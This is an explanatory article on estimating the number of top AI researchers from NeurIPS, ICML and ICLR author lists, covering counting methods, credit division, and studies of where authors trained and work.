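# Measures of top AI research talent from conference authorship and citations

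## What a count of top AI researchers is for

Measures of top AI research talent estimate how many people do the strongest research in artificial intelligence, and where they trained and work. Analysts build these measures mostly from public records, especially the author lists of leading conferences and researchers' citation counts. Think tanks use them to gauge national strength. Some forecasters would like to use them to estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. One way to guess when AGI will arrive is to look at how much research effort has gone into AI so far and how fast that effort is growing.

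Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, made a detailed forecast of this kind for the funder Open Philanthropy. He wanted the growth rate of the number of AI researchers, "ideally controlling for their quality". None of the sources he reviewed directly reported even the unadjusted growth rate, so he relied mainly on the growth in peer-reviewed papers. Counts of top researchers might fill that gap, though nearly all of their makers had another purpose in mind.

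### Three counts of the same ten people

The simplest measure is the raw headcount, the number of people who do or publish AI research in a year. An elite count includes only researchers who meet some quality bar that year. A quality-weighted headcount includes everyone and adds up weights meant to reflect how much each person contributes.

Suppose a field has ten researchers and each one's yearly contribution could be measured in points, which is impossible in practice. The strongest produces 40 points, the next 20, the next 10, and the other seven produce 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 2, for a total of 100. The raw headcount is 10. The elite count, which includes researchers with at least 10 points, is 3. The quality-weighted headcount gives a researcher with the average contribution, 10 points, a weight of 1. The strongest researcher has a weight of 4 and the two weakest have 0.2 each, and the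 weights add up to 10.

Now let the field double in size. What happens to the three counts depends on who the newcomers are.

| | At the start | Ten newcomers of 2 points each join | Ten newcomers just like the first ten join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw headcount | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Elite count (10 points or more) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Quality-weighted headcount | 10 | 12 | 20 |

If the newcomers are weak researchers, the headcount doubles but the field's output rises by only a fifth. A forecaster who used headcount to measure research effort would greatly overstate its growth.

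Real scientific output is lopsided in roughly this way. Under Lotka's law, a rule of thumb from 1926, the number of authors with *n* papers falls off as 1/*n*², so about six authors in ten would write a single paper. This concentration alone doesn't show that adding many average researchers adds little, though people often draw that conclusion from it. In the right-hand column of the table, output is just as concentrated as at the start, yet all three counts double. The conclusion also requires the newcomers to be weaker, as a group, than the people already there.

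A boom in AI may mostly bring in less talented people, because those with the most talent for the field and the most interest in it joined before there was much money in it. But fame and high salaries may also attract very strong people who would otherwise have done something else. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) mentions people joining the field from backgrounds as far apart as statistical physics and psychology, which is some sign of wider recruitment but doesn't show how good the newcomers are. Whether they are as strong as earlier entrants is an empirical question, and it is the best reason for wanting a count of top researchers over time alongside the count of all researchers.

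Both alternatives to the headcount have flaws. The elite count in the example ignores seven people who produce 30 of the 100 points, and it treats the researcher with 40 points and the one with 10 as equals. The quality-weighted headcount avoids both faults, but it requires weights that nobody observes. It also assumes that contributions add up, although a star may get so much done because a modest engineer keeps the experiments running. Analysts mostly build elite counts because it is easy to check whether a person passed a bar, usually a paper at one of three conferences.

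### How a conference chooses its papers

Researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI behind most recent progress, publish their main results more at yearly conferences than in journals. The three dominant conferences are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). NeurIPS is the largest, with 7,896 papers in its main track in 2026, according to Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*, a guide from the cloud-computing company Nebius. ICML (2026) accepted 6,552 of 24,661 submissions. The main track consists of the ordinary peer-reviewed papers. Workshops and special tracks, such as those for position papers or datasets, choose their papers by separate procedures, so a careful count leaves them out or treats them separately.

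NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) set 6 May as the deadline for full papers and 24 September as the date for telling authors the outcome. The main-track handbook of NeurIPS (2026) sets out the steps in between. Authors submit anonymous papers with up to nine pages of main text. Reviewers, many of whom have also submitted papers, bid for the submissions they would like to read. They grade each assigned paper for quality, clarity, significance and originality, and give it an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept, for a technically flawless paper with groundbreaking impact). An area chair responsible for a batch of papers writes a first summary of the reviews and tells the authors what might change the outcome. The authors reply, the reviewers and area chair discuss the reply, and the area chair recommends a decision. A senior area chair then reviews the decisions with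 several area chairs to keep their standards consistent, and the programme chairs oversee the whole process.

So a paper's average score does not decide whether it is accepted. The 2025 programme chairs say they often sided with an area chair who argued strongly for a paper the reviewers disliked, and rejected some highly rated papers because an area chair had found a serious flaw.

Most accepted papers become posters, where an author stands beside a printed sheet and explains the work to whoever stops. The organisers choose a few papers as spotlights, which get special notice, and fewer still as orals, which get a talk. The NeurIPS 2025 main track had 4,525 ordinary posters, 688 spotlights and 77 orals, according to a breakdown posted on the CSPaper forum by a user called root. ICML's organisers described that year's 313 spotlights as the submissions their committee recommended most highly,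 2.6% of the total, in an email quoted in the forum thread *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?*

Analysts have good reasons to use these conferences. Experts review each paper without being told who wrote it, though authors may post a named copy online, so reviewers often find out. Most papers are rejected. The author lists are public and appear every year. Strong researchers want to send their best work because a paper there helps a career almost anywhere. myhuiban's *Conference Information* shows NeurIPS in the top class of two rankings of academic venues, the China Computer Federation's and Brazil's Qualis. Authorship is also steadier than attendance, which depends on the format of the meeting. NeurIPS (2025) put attendance at 22,823 for the online conference of 2020 and at 15,390 for New Orleans two years later, a drop of about a third that nobody attributes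 to a shrinking field.

An acceptance rate describes papers, though, and a talent count is about people. One strong paper may have ten authors, including a student who ran a single experiment, and the rate leaves out people who never submit. The rate also depends on which submissions are counted. ICLR (2026) received 19,525 valid submissions, accepted 5,355 and reports an acceptance rate of 27.4%. But authors withdrew 5,042 of those submissions, and the chairs rejected another 779 for breaking rules on procedure or content. Of the 13,763 papers that received a decision, 39% were accepted. Many of the withdrawals presumably followed discouraging reviews, so the lower figure is defensible, but "the top quarter" is still a less precise description of the accepted papers than it sounds.

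### Where to draw the line

An elite count needs one of three cut-off rules. A fixed-number rule includes, say, the thousand most-cited researchers each year. A fixed-share rule includes the top 2% of the field, whatever its size. A fixed-bar rule includes everyone who meets a set standard, such as a minimum number of citations or a paper at NeurIPS.

A fixed number, a fixed share and a fixed bar can all produce the same list of names in a single year, but the choice between them matters a great deal over time. A fixed number of people cannot grow. A fixed share grows exactly as fast as the field, even if every newcomer is weak. Only a fixed bar can show whether the top group has grown faster or slower than the rest of the field, and only if the bar hasn't moved.

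There are reasons to doubt that acceptance at a conference is a fixed standard. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, and the main track accepted 24.52% of the 2025 submissions, a rate the programme chairs call on par with previous years. The chairs are optimistic that their decisions matched the standard of earlier conferences, and they add that space at the venue played a negligible part. They may be right, but the steady rate is weak evidence for it. A committee that accepted the best quarter of submissions each year would produce the same rate, and its standard would rise or fall with the quality of the submissions. To that extent, acceptance behaves like a fixed share of submitted papers, which is not quite the same as a fixed share of researchers.

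The number of orals at ICML has stayed about the same, presumably because a conference has only so many hours for talks. ICML had 166 long talks in 2021 and 144 orals in 2024, according to the figures in the forum thread, and papers.cool's *ICML.2026* (2026), an index of papers, lists 168 orals for 2026. Between 2021 and 2026, the number of accepted papers rose from 1,184 to 6,552. An analyst would therefore find almost no growth in the elite at ICML if they counted oral presenters, but a great deal if they counted all authors. They would learn little from either result about how many excellent researchers there are.

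### Shares in one year, growth over decades

Most of this is harmless when comparing countries. The best-known example is the think tank MacroPolo's tracker, which treats NeurIPS authors as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers and a narrower group as the top 2%. MacroPolo focuses on these people because it believes they are the most likely to make breakthroughs and find new commercial uses, according to *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). The purpose was openly geopolitical. The Paulson Institute announced the first edition in *New report assesses the global balance and flow of top AI talent*, which presents it as part of an honest assessment of the competition between the United States and China. The website AI World has since built on MacroPolo's work using NeurIPS 2025 authors.

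Such a comparison needs each country's share of the top group in a given year. Everyone who submitted that year faced the same committee, so a change in the acceptance standard since the last edition matters little, as long as it affects all countries equally. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 2,671 in 2022, but MacroPolo could compare national shares for the two years without asking whether the number of top researchers worldwide had also almost doubled.

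A forecaster can use an effort-based prior, a starting probability for when AGI will arrive that is based on how much research effort has failed to produce it so far and how fast that effort is growing. In Davidson's version, each 1% rise in total researcher-years to date (a researcher-year is one person's research for one year) is a trial that might have produced AGI, and each failure lowers the estimated chance for the next trial. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example in which a chance of 1 in 100 falls to 1 in 200 after a hundred failures.

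Because a trial is a percentage rise, the size of the workforce doesn't affect the forecast. If a forecaster counted only one researcher in ten in every year since the field began, the total would be ten times smaller but would rise by the same percentages, so the forecast would be the same. National shares don't affect it either. An elite count can contribute only a growth rate that differs from the whole field's, which a fixed number or a fixed share cannot supply. The sources Davidson found suggested growth rates anywhere from 3% to 21% a year, so there is room for a better figure.

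The rate also has to cover a long period. Davidson counts from 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that most people take as the beginning of AI research. NeurIPS first met in 1987, when, as Sokolov and Kogan recall, about 600 scientists came to Denver and the proceedings held 90 papers. A series built on NeurIPS authors therefore has no data for the first 31 years, and ICLR (2026) traces its own meetings back only to 2013. When trials are defined as percentage rises, the missing decades matter even if hardly anyone worked on AI then, because a small field goes through as many trials in a year as a large one growing at the same rate.

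## Counting authors at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR

For the years these conferences cover, anyone can look up who wrote the papers. But to turn the author lists into a number of people, an analyst has to decide which papers to count, work out which names refer to the same person, and choose how to divide the credit for a paper among its authors. Some of these choices only raise or lower the total, but others change how fast it seems to grow, which is worse for a forecast.

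### Collecting the papers

The papers themselves are easy to find. In *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?*, Ma, Yao and colleagues (2025) collected the main-track papers of seven AI conferences from 2014 to 2024, including NeurIPS and ICLR but not ICML. They took the titles from each conference's official proceedings or, for ICLR, from OpenReview, the website it uses for peer review. They then looked up each title in Semantic Scholar, a database of papers and citations, and found 99.3% of them. After removing duplicates and incomplete records, they had 18,701 papers from NeurIPS and 7,691 from ICLR.

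A separate count for ICLR is nearly the same. The yearly figures in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) add up to 7,512 accepted papers for 2017 to 2024. The larger total has 179 more papers, presumably mostly from the small meetings of 2014 to 2016.

Deciding which tracks to include is harder, because the tracks keep changing. NeurIPS's *2026 Conference* page has separate calls for the main track, evaluations and datasets, position papers and reproducibility, among others. The position-paper track began as a pilot in 2025, when NeurIPS (2025) received nearly 700 submissions and gave 496 full consideration. The 2026 programme also includes 88 papers that journals had already accepted and that NeurIPS (2026) invited for presentation at the conference.

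Leaving out these side tracks keeps the method of review the same for every paper, but it can also remove researchers from the count when their work is no weaker than before. When a conference opens a track for datasets, for example, some papers that would have competed in the main track go there instead. Conferences also differ in which kinds of papers they put in the main track. When Sokolov and Kogan compared the topics of the 2026 papers, they excluded work on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems, which removed 440 of ICLR's 5,355 papers and none of the main-track papers at NeurIPS.

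Official summaries can mix tracks. The NeurIPS 2025 fact sheet lists 5,290 accepted papers, which is the main-track total, and 87 orals. The main track had only 77 orals, so the other ten presumably came from elsewhere in the programme. It seems best to count only the main track, then check whether adding the side tracks changes the measured growth.

### Telling people apart

A runner-up for a best paper award at NeurIPS 2025 has eight authors, two of them called Yang Yue. One of the journal papers in the 2026 programme has four authors, including two called Hao Wang. Software that treated identical names as one person would count one author too few on each paper. These cases are easy to fix, since nobody is listed twice on the same paper, but when two people called Hao Wang write separate papers, their names alone don't show that they are different people.

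Chinese names cause most of the difficulty in telling authors apart, because they are common at these conferences and different names often look identical in Latin letters. MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), a precursor to its tracker, found 1,087 authors with Chinese surnames at NeurIPS 2018, compared with 3,824 authors in the main group it studied.

The opposite mistake is to count one person twice because their name is spelled two ways. The 2025 fact sheet omits the accent in the physicist Marc Mézard's surname, so a program that looks for exact matches would count Mezard and Mézard as two people.

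Shared names make the count too low and variant spellings make it too high, and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel. The error from shared names is also likely to grow with the field, because few people in a group of a thousand have the same full name, but many in a group of thirty thousand do. A count based on names alone will therefore tend to understate growth. It will also include very productive researchers who don't exist, since three people called Hao Wang with two papers each are counted as one person with six.

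OpenReview's numbered profiles solve much of this. When NeurIPS (2026) announced its best papers, it linked each author to a profile. The profile address for Yang Chen, who worked on the winning paper *Nemotron-Cascade*, ends in "Yang_Chen10", which distinguishes this researcher from others with the same name. The profiles persist across conferences, according to NeurIPS's *main track handbook 2026*, so an analyst can follow the same person from ICLR in April to NeurIPS in December. This matters because adding up the conferences' separate author counts would include some people two or three times.

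Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) note in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that NeurIPS first ran its whole review process on OpenReview in 2021. For earlier years, an analyst has to use names, affiliations and co-authors to tell authors apart, and the change of method could easily look like a change in the number of researchers. An analyst could test how much this matters by counting a recent year's authors by OpenReview profile and again by name alone. The gap would give a rough upper limit on the error from shared names in earlier years, when the conferences were smaller.

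*ML Publication Trends* (Lodha, 2025), a student project on papers from all three conferences, found 12,887 different ways of writing an affiliation and used a language model to convert them to standard institution names. It gave each author-institution pair its own row, so someone who listed both Stanford and Google on one paper appears twice. That is reasonable for ranking institutions but not for counting people.

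Lodha's summary also lists 38,510 papers but only 18,345 of these rows, which is impossible because every paper has at least one author. The row count is most likely missing a digit. Lodha reports that the institution was unknown in 4,028 rows, or 2.19% of the total, which implies about 184,000 rows, nearly five per paper.

### Dividing the credit

Suppose a conference accepts four papers. The first lists Lind, Sato, Haas and Okafor, in that order. The second lists Lind, Mbeki, Haas and Okafor, and the third lists Sato, Mbeki, Tran and Okafor. Reyes writes the fourth alone. Okafor runs the laboratory and is listed last on all its papers.

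An analyst can give every author full credit for each paper, credit only the first author, or use fractional counting, which divides one point equally among the authors.

| Researcher | Papers as any author | Papers as first author | Fractional credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okafor | **3** | 0 | 0.75 |
| Lind | 2 | **2** | 0.5 |
| Sato | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Haas | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mbeki | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reyes | 1 | 1 | **1** |
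| Tran | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

Okafor is the top researcher if every author gets full credit, Lind if only first authors do, and Reyes under fractional counting. The rule also changes the size of the group. Seven people wrote at least one paper, but only three of them were first authors. Fractional credits always add up to the number of papers, in this case four, so a yearly total of them only repeats the paper count. To count people, the analyst has to set a minimum credit, and a minimum of 0.75 would include only Okafor and Reyes.

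Now suppose that the following year's four papers are the same, except that each team is twice as large and all the extra authors are newcomers. The number of authors rises from 7 to 20. The number of first authors is still 3, and nobody reaches 0.75, because Reyes now has half a point and Okafor has less. The elite would almost triple under one rule, stay the same size under another and vanish under the third, all for the same number of papers.

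Real teams have grown in this way, though more slowly. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026) report in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* that the average number of authors on a NeurIPS paper roughly tripled between 1987 and 2024. Sokolov and Kogan found that 7% of main-track papers at NeurIPS in 2026 and 14% at ICLR had ten or more authors. Among papers on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, the figures were 21% and 42%. If more research moved to agents, the number of authors would therefore rise even if the number of papers stayed the same.

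Some of that increase may reflect more work per paper. *Nemotron-Cascade*, on training a model to reason in many domains, has twelve authors. Another of the 2026 best papers, on comparing how neural networks represent information, has two. The larger project may well have taken several times as much work, and a count of first authors wouldn't reflect this.

The first author isn't always the person who did the most, either. *Nemotron-Cascade* lists its first nine authors alphabetically by given name. A 2025 runner-up on the theory of online learning lists its four authors alphabetically by surname, which is common in mathematical work. First-author counts are still a useful check. If the number of authors rises much faster than the number of first authors, larger teams probably account for part of the growth.

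### The yearly figures

No single source has the whole series, so the table below combines several. The NeurIPS figures for 2022 to 2024 come from Paper Copilot's *nips statistics*, an online tally, and the ICLR figures up to 2025 come from Jung and colleagues. The ICML data for 2026 come from 陈 (2026), *ICML 精选 Spotlight Poster 汇总*, an article from the Chinese technology site Leiphone. A dash means the table gives no figure for that year.

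| Year | NeurIPS papers | NeurIPS orals | ICML papers | ICML orals | ICLR papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 412 | – | – | – | – |
| 2017 | – | – | – | – | 198 |
| 2018 | – | – | – | – | 336 |
| 2019 | 1,428 | – | – | – | 502 |
| 2020 | – | – | – | – | 687 |
| 2021 | 2,334 | 55 | 1,184 | 166 | 859 |
| 2022 | 2,671 | – | – | – | 1,094 |
| 2023 | 3,218 | 67 | – | – | 1,573 |
| 2024 | 4,035 | 61 | – | 144 | 2,263 |
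| 2025 | 5,290 | 77 | – | – | 3,704 |
| 2026 | 7,896 | – | 6,352 | 168 | 5,355 |

Most disagreements between sources are tiny. For example, another tally has 4,036 NeurIPS papers for 2024, and Paper Copilot has 15 fewer than the official total for 2025. The gap is larger for ICML in 2026, where Sokolov and Kogan also count 6,352 papers but ICML's own total is 6,552. The extra 200 might be papers from another track, though nobody explains them. The NeurIPS figure for 2021 includes 92 papers that got in only because the organisers tested their reviewing by sending a tenth of the submissions to two committees, and generally accepted a paper if either committee recommended it.

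The choice of conference makes far more difference than any of this. Between 2021 and 2026, the number of accepted papers grew 3.4-fold at NeurIPS, 5.4-fold at ICML and 6.2-fold at ICLR. ICLR is the youngest of the three and had the most room to grow. A researcher who switches from NeurIPS to ICLR adds to ICLR's growth without adding anyone to the field, so pooling the three is safer. Together they accepted 4,377 papers in 2021 and about 19,600 in 2026, a 4.5-fold rise, although AI-written papers may account for part of the recent jump.

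Figures for people are much scarcer. For NeurIPS 2018, MacroPolo counted 3,824 people who wrote what it calls "upper-tier (but not elite)" papers, where "elite" means orals. That number therefore seems to leave out people who wrote only oral papers. MacroPolo counted 113 oral authors, so the full total is between 3,824 and 3,937, at most 3% more than the first count.

In *Publication Trends in Artificial Intelligence Conferences*, Azad and Banu (2024) counted more than 13,000 unique authors at NeurIPS in 2023. They studied 87,137 papers from eleven AI conferences between 2014 and 2023, using the conferences' websites and DBLP, a public bibliography of computer science. They gave every author full credit and counted each person once per conference per year. Compared with MacroPolo's figure, their count implies that the number of NeurIPS authors rose about 3.3-fold in five years.

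That comparison is less reliable than it looks because Azad and Banu don't specify which tracks they included, and NeurIPS had added a datasets track since 2018. They also don't explain how they separated people with the same name. They chart the number of authors at all three conferences but give a number only for NeurIPS.

If all 13,000 people wrote main-track papers, there were about four distinct authors per paper in 2023. At the same ratio, NeurIPS 2026 papers would have about 32,000 distinct authors. This is only a rough guess, since teams may have grown since 2023, and an actual count would be better.

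Orals are as poor a guide to the size of the elite at NeurIPS as at ICML. Their number rose from 55 to 77 between 2021 and 2025, while the number of accepted papers more than doubled. The number of spotlights has changed erratically, from 260 in 2021 to 378 in 2023, 326 in 2024 and 688 in 2025. Orals and spotlights together fell from 445 in 2023 to 387 in 2024, although the conference accepted a quarter more papers, and then almost doubled in 2025. The number of outstanding researchers is very unlikely to have changed in the same way.

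MacroPolo's 113 for 2018 is also the only count here of oral authors rather than oral papers. Counting them for other years would not take long, because each year has fewer than eighty author lists to check. The counts would still depend on the number of talks and the size of the teams.

### Prolific authors and submission caps

Azad and Banu focused mainly on prolific authors, whom they define as people with at least five papers at the same conference in the same year. They admit that this threshold is arbitrary. More than 250 people met it at NeurIPS in 2023, or about 2% of the authors. One person had over 80 papers across the eleven conferences that year. At CVPR, a large computer vision conference, about 1% of the authors together had their names on more than half of the papers in 2023.

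This apparently extreme concentration of talent depends heavily on how coauthors are credited. If a typical paper had five authors and one of them was prolific, fractional counting would give the prolific group about a tenth of the credit for the conference's papers, not half. Azad and Banu doubt that anyone can contribute substantially to 25 papers at one conference in a year, and they point out that students and junior researchers do much of the work. A threshold of five papers would probably select the heads of large laboratories more than the people with the best ideas. It would also become easier to meet as laboratories grew.

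The rise in prolific authors affects the count even if each person is counted only once, because people who submit more papers are more likely to appear at all. Suppose every submission has an independent one-in-four chance of acceptance. If a thousand researchers each submit one paper a year, about 250 of them will be on the author list in any given year. If they each put their names on four, about 680 will be, so the count nearly triples even though the field is no larger.

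Counting everyone who appears at least once in three years would reduce the distortion. For the same thousand people, the count would then be about 580 if each submitted one paper a year and about 970 if each submitted four. A three-year window also keeps researchers in the count when they have a bad year, though it makes sudden changes harder to see.

Some conferences limit how many papers one person can submit. IJCAI, a long-established general AI conference, allows eight a year. Azad and Banu found that its numbers of papers and authors have levelled off while those of most other conferences kept rising, which they attribute to the cap.

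Very few authors come near eight submissions, so it isn't obvious how a limit on papers per person would hold down the number of authors, but it could do so indirectly. A laboratory head who would otherwise have signed twenty papers has to take his or her name off twelve of them or send those twelve to another conference. Sending them elsewhere also removes the students who wrote them from IJCAI's author list, while taking off only the head's name hardly changes the count.

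IJCAI may also have levelled off because researchers prefer to publish elsewhere. Its papers averaged 37 citations in Ma and colleagues' data, compared with 127 at NeurIPS and 230 at ICLR. Separating the two explanations would require comparing IJCAI before and after it introduced the cap, ideally alongside a similar conference without one. Azad and Banu didn't do this, so the cap is only a plausible cause of the flat numbers.

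ICLR will cap submissions at twenty per author in 2027, a much looser limit than IJCAI's. At ICLR's 2026 acceptance rate of 27.4%, a person who submitted twenty papers could expect five or six acceptances, enough to count as prolific under Azad and Banu's definition. The cap will probably shorten the longest publication lists but have little direct effect on the number of authors. Analysts should still mark the 2027 rule change in their data, because some laboratories may move their surplus papers to NeurIPS or ICML, and a series based on ICLR alone would show those authors as a loss.

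## Tracing where top authors trained and worked

A conference's author list gives names and employers, but not where the authors grew up or took their first degrees, so someone has to look that up for each person. MacroPolo did this for samples of NeurIPS authors and published the results as national shares, and several other groups have now done the same for NeurIPS 2025. National shares don't affect a forecast of AGI, but these studies are the source of the label "top 20%" for NeurIPS authors and contain a few counts of people that go back to 2009.

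### The first study, on NeurIPS 2018

MacroPolo looked up all 113 oral-paper authors and found that ten, about 9%, were Chinese-born. All ten worked at an American institution or were about to join one.

For the other 3,824 authors, it researched only 69 people, drawn at random from the 1,087 with Chinese surnames. From this sample it estimated that 955 of the 3,824, or a quarter, were Chinese-born. That implies that about 88% of those with Chinese surnames were born in China. The rest presumably came from places like Singapore, or from Chinese families in America.

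MacroPolo saved a lot of work by drawing its sample of 69 people only from authors with Chinese surnames. This gave the 25% a margin of error of about 2 points, but missed any Chinese-born authors whose surnames didn't look Chinese. If MacroPolo had drawn the 69 at random from all 3,824 authors, the margin would have been about 10 points, using the usual formula for 95% confidence, 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share and *n* is the sample size.

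MacroPolo gives a margin of 7.8 points, which is almost exactly what the formula yields for the 88% but too narrow for some of the other results. For example, MacroPolo reports that 59% of the Chinese-born group worked at American institutions, but only about 61 people in the sample were Chinese-born, so the margin is about 12 points. MacroPolo also found that 78% of those who went to graduate school in America stayed there, but this figure comes from 14 people, and MacroPolo warns that it could be off by 22 points.

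The figure for oral authors has no sampling error, because MacroPolo checked all of them, but it can change a lot from year to year. Jeffrey Ding's earlier analysis, which MacroPolo cites, put the Chinese share of oral authors at 14% in 2017, compared with 9% a year later. There are so few oral authors that one more oral paper by five Chinese-born authors would have raised the 2018 figure to 13%.

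### What counts as origin and workplace

"Chinese-born" is a loose description of what MacroPolo measured. It assigned people to the country of their high school if it could find one, and otherwise to the country of their undergraduate university. Someone who left China at 18 to study in California therefore counted as American unless MacroPolo knew their high school. The later studies define origin by the first degree alone, so their "Chinese-origin" researchers are people with a Chinese undergraduate degree. This is a reasonable way to study where talent trains, but it does not establish nationality.

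MacroPolo classified workplaces by the location of the employer's headquarters, so in its own example, a researcher at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing counts as working for an American institution. This rule can change which country gets credit for important research. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix, recounts the career of Kaiming He, who studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, took a doctorate in Hong Kong and joined that same Microsoft laboratory. There he and his colleagues wrote the ResNet paper on training very deep neural networks, which is the most cited research of this century by *Nature*'s count. The headquarters rule would credit the paper to the United States.

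### The 2019 and 2022 editions

The first full tracker, described in MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), traced 675 NeurIPS 2019 authors, regardless of country. The Paulson Institute, which ran MacroPolo, credits the work to Matt Sheehan and Ishan Banerjee. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) restates the main results. Of those traced, 29% had first degrees from China, 20% from the United States and 17% from Europe. American institutions employed 59% of them, Chinese institutions 11% and European ones 10%.

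America's lead depended on immigration. Only 31% of the researchers at American institutions had been undergraduates in the United States. Of the authors with first degrees from China, 56% were in the United States and 34% in China.

That last figure is based on where people were physically located. Going by institution instead, Sheehan and Zhuang put 37% of the same group at Chinese institutions, only three points higher. The increase is a little surprising, because laboratories like Microsoft's in Beijing are in China but belong to American companies, which should make the institution figure lower. Chinese companies' laboratories in America may have more than offset this, or the two figures may treat Hong Kong differently.

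In the second edition, which covered NeurIPS 2022, the share of authors with Chinese first degrees had risen from 29% to 47%, according to MacroPolo. American institutions employed 42% of authors and Chinese ones 28%. Researchers were also less mobile. In 2022, 42% worked outside the country of their first degree, which MacroPolo describes as a fall of 13 percentage points. That implies 55% in 2019, but the first edition reported 53%, so a figure or a definition must have changed slightly between editions.

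### How exact the shares are

For the 29% in 2019, the formula gives a margin of 3.4 points if MacroPolo drew the 675 people individually. But MacroPolo picked papers at random and looked up everyone who wrote them, according to *Global AI Talent Flows* (2021), a blog post about the tracker. Co-authors often come from the same country, so a Tsinghua paper's fourth author adds much less information than an author drawn from elsewhere in the programme.

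Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance (the square of the standard error) by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. Here *m* is the number of authors per paper and ρ is the correlation between co-authors, which is 0 if co-authors are no more alike than strangers and 1 if co-authors always come from the same country. Anyone with MacroPolo's records could calculate ρ. The table uses several values of ρ and assumes four authors per paper.

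| ρ | Chance that a China-trained author's co-author is also China-trained | Number of independent authors who would be as informative | Margin on the 29% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 675 | ±3.4 points |
| 0.3 | 50% | 355 | ±4.7 points |
| 0.6 | 72% | 241 | ±5.7 points |
| 1 | 100% | 169 | ±6.8 points |

The true margin of error is probably in the middle rows, so a fair estimate for 2019 is 29%, give or take about five points. The rise to 47% in 2022 is much too large to be sampling error. Even if ρ were 0.6 and the 2022 sample were no larger than the 2019 one, the margin on the difference would be about 8.5 points, and the share rose by 18. Smaller differences are less reliable. MacroPolo ranked China (10.6% of the workforce) just above Europe (10.2%) in 2019, but a different sample of papers could easily have reversed that order.

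Sampling whole papers also favours people who publish more, and a bigger sample wouldn't remove this bias. A person with three accepted papers is about three times as likely to be included as a person with one. Unless the analyst corrects for this, the results are closer to an average over authorships than over individual people, and they lean towards the heads of large laboratories.

### The same hundred people, six years later

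Exactly 100 of the 675 authors in the 2019 sample had first degrees from Chinese institutions and worked at American ones. In late 2025, Sheehan and Zhuang looked up where they were. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were still doctoral students or postdocs.

With only 100 people in the sample, the true share who stayed could be from about 79% to 92%. Even the low end of that range rules out a mass return. If people left at a steady pace, a little over 2% left each year.

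Over the same period, the share of China-trained NeurIPS authors who work in China roughly doubled. This is consistent with the previous finding because the two findings concern different people. NeurIPS had about 5,000 authors in 2019 and 25,677 in 2025, so even if every 2019 author had published there again in 2025, they would have made up less than a fifth of that year's total. Most of the change must therefore come from newer researchers who never left China, as Sheehan and Zhuang also suspect.

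The ten who moved to China included five professors at leading Chinese universities and Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models. Each person counts equally in these figures, so Yang counts as much as a postdoc who stayed in the United States. Losing ten people in a hundred could therefore mean losing much more or less than a tenth of the group's research.

### Several counts of NeurIPS 2025

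MacroPolo closed in 2025, and Carnegie China, a branch of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, continued the series. The Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, traced more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025. Of those traced, 57% had first degrees from China and 13% from the United States. More now worked in China (41%) than in the United States (34%).

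The sample is about fifteen times as large as MacroPolo's in 2019, but it isn't random, so it doesn't have the margin of error of about a point that a random sample of its size would. Stan (2026) explains in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that Ma and Yang took career histories from OpenReview, where researchers fill in their own, and used only people whose record ran from first degree to current job. A doctoral student will probably list a bachelor's degree from three years ago, but a professor who graduated in 1988 may not.

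This could well inflate the Chinese share, because China's researchers are younger. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that nearly half of them are still in education, compared with around 30% in the West. Its figures come from a separate analysis of NeurIPS 2025, which was also the basis for The Economist's *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent*. That analysis found that 51% of authors had started out in China, according to 凤凰网. This is six points lower than Ma and Yang's figure.

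Different treatment of the untraced authors could by itself explain the gap. If 57% of the 40% whom Ma and Yang traced had Chinese degrees, but only 47% of the rest did, the share for the whole conference would be 51%. Nobody has shown that this is the reason, and The Economist's figure has an error of its own. The two studies agree on the share of China-trained authors who still work in China, with 69% in one and nearly 70% in the other. That makes sense, since missing histories would distort the mix of nationalities more than they would distort where people within one group work.

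| Conference | Source of the figures | First degree in China | Work in US | Work in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2019 | Sheehan and Zhuang | 29% | 59% | 11% |
| NeurIPS 2022 | MacroPolo; Sheehan and Zhuang | 47% | 42% | 28% |
| NeurIPS 2022, restated | Carnegie Endowment | 46% | 46% | 27% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | The Economist, as reported by 凤凰网 and City AM | 51% | – | 37% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Carnegie Endowment | 57% | 34% | 41% |

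The restated figures for 2022 make later changes harder to measure. America's share of the workforce fell by 12 points in three years if it started at 46%, but only by 8 if it started at 42%. Ma and Yang say they kept to MacroPolo's method, so the difference may come from a small change in how they classified employers or handled missing records.

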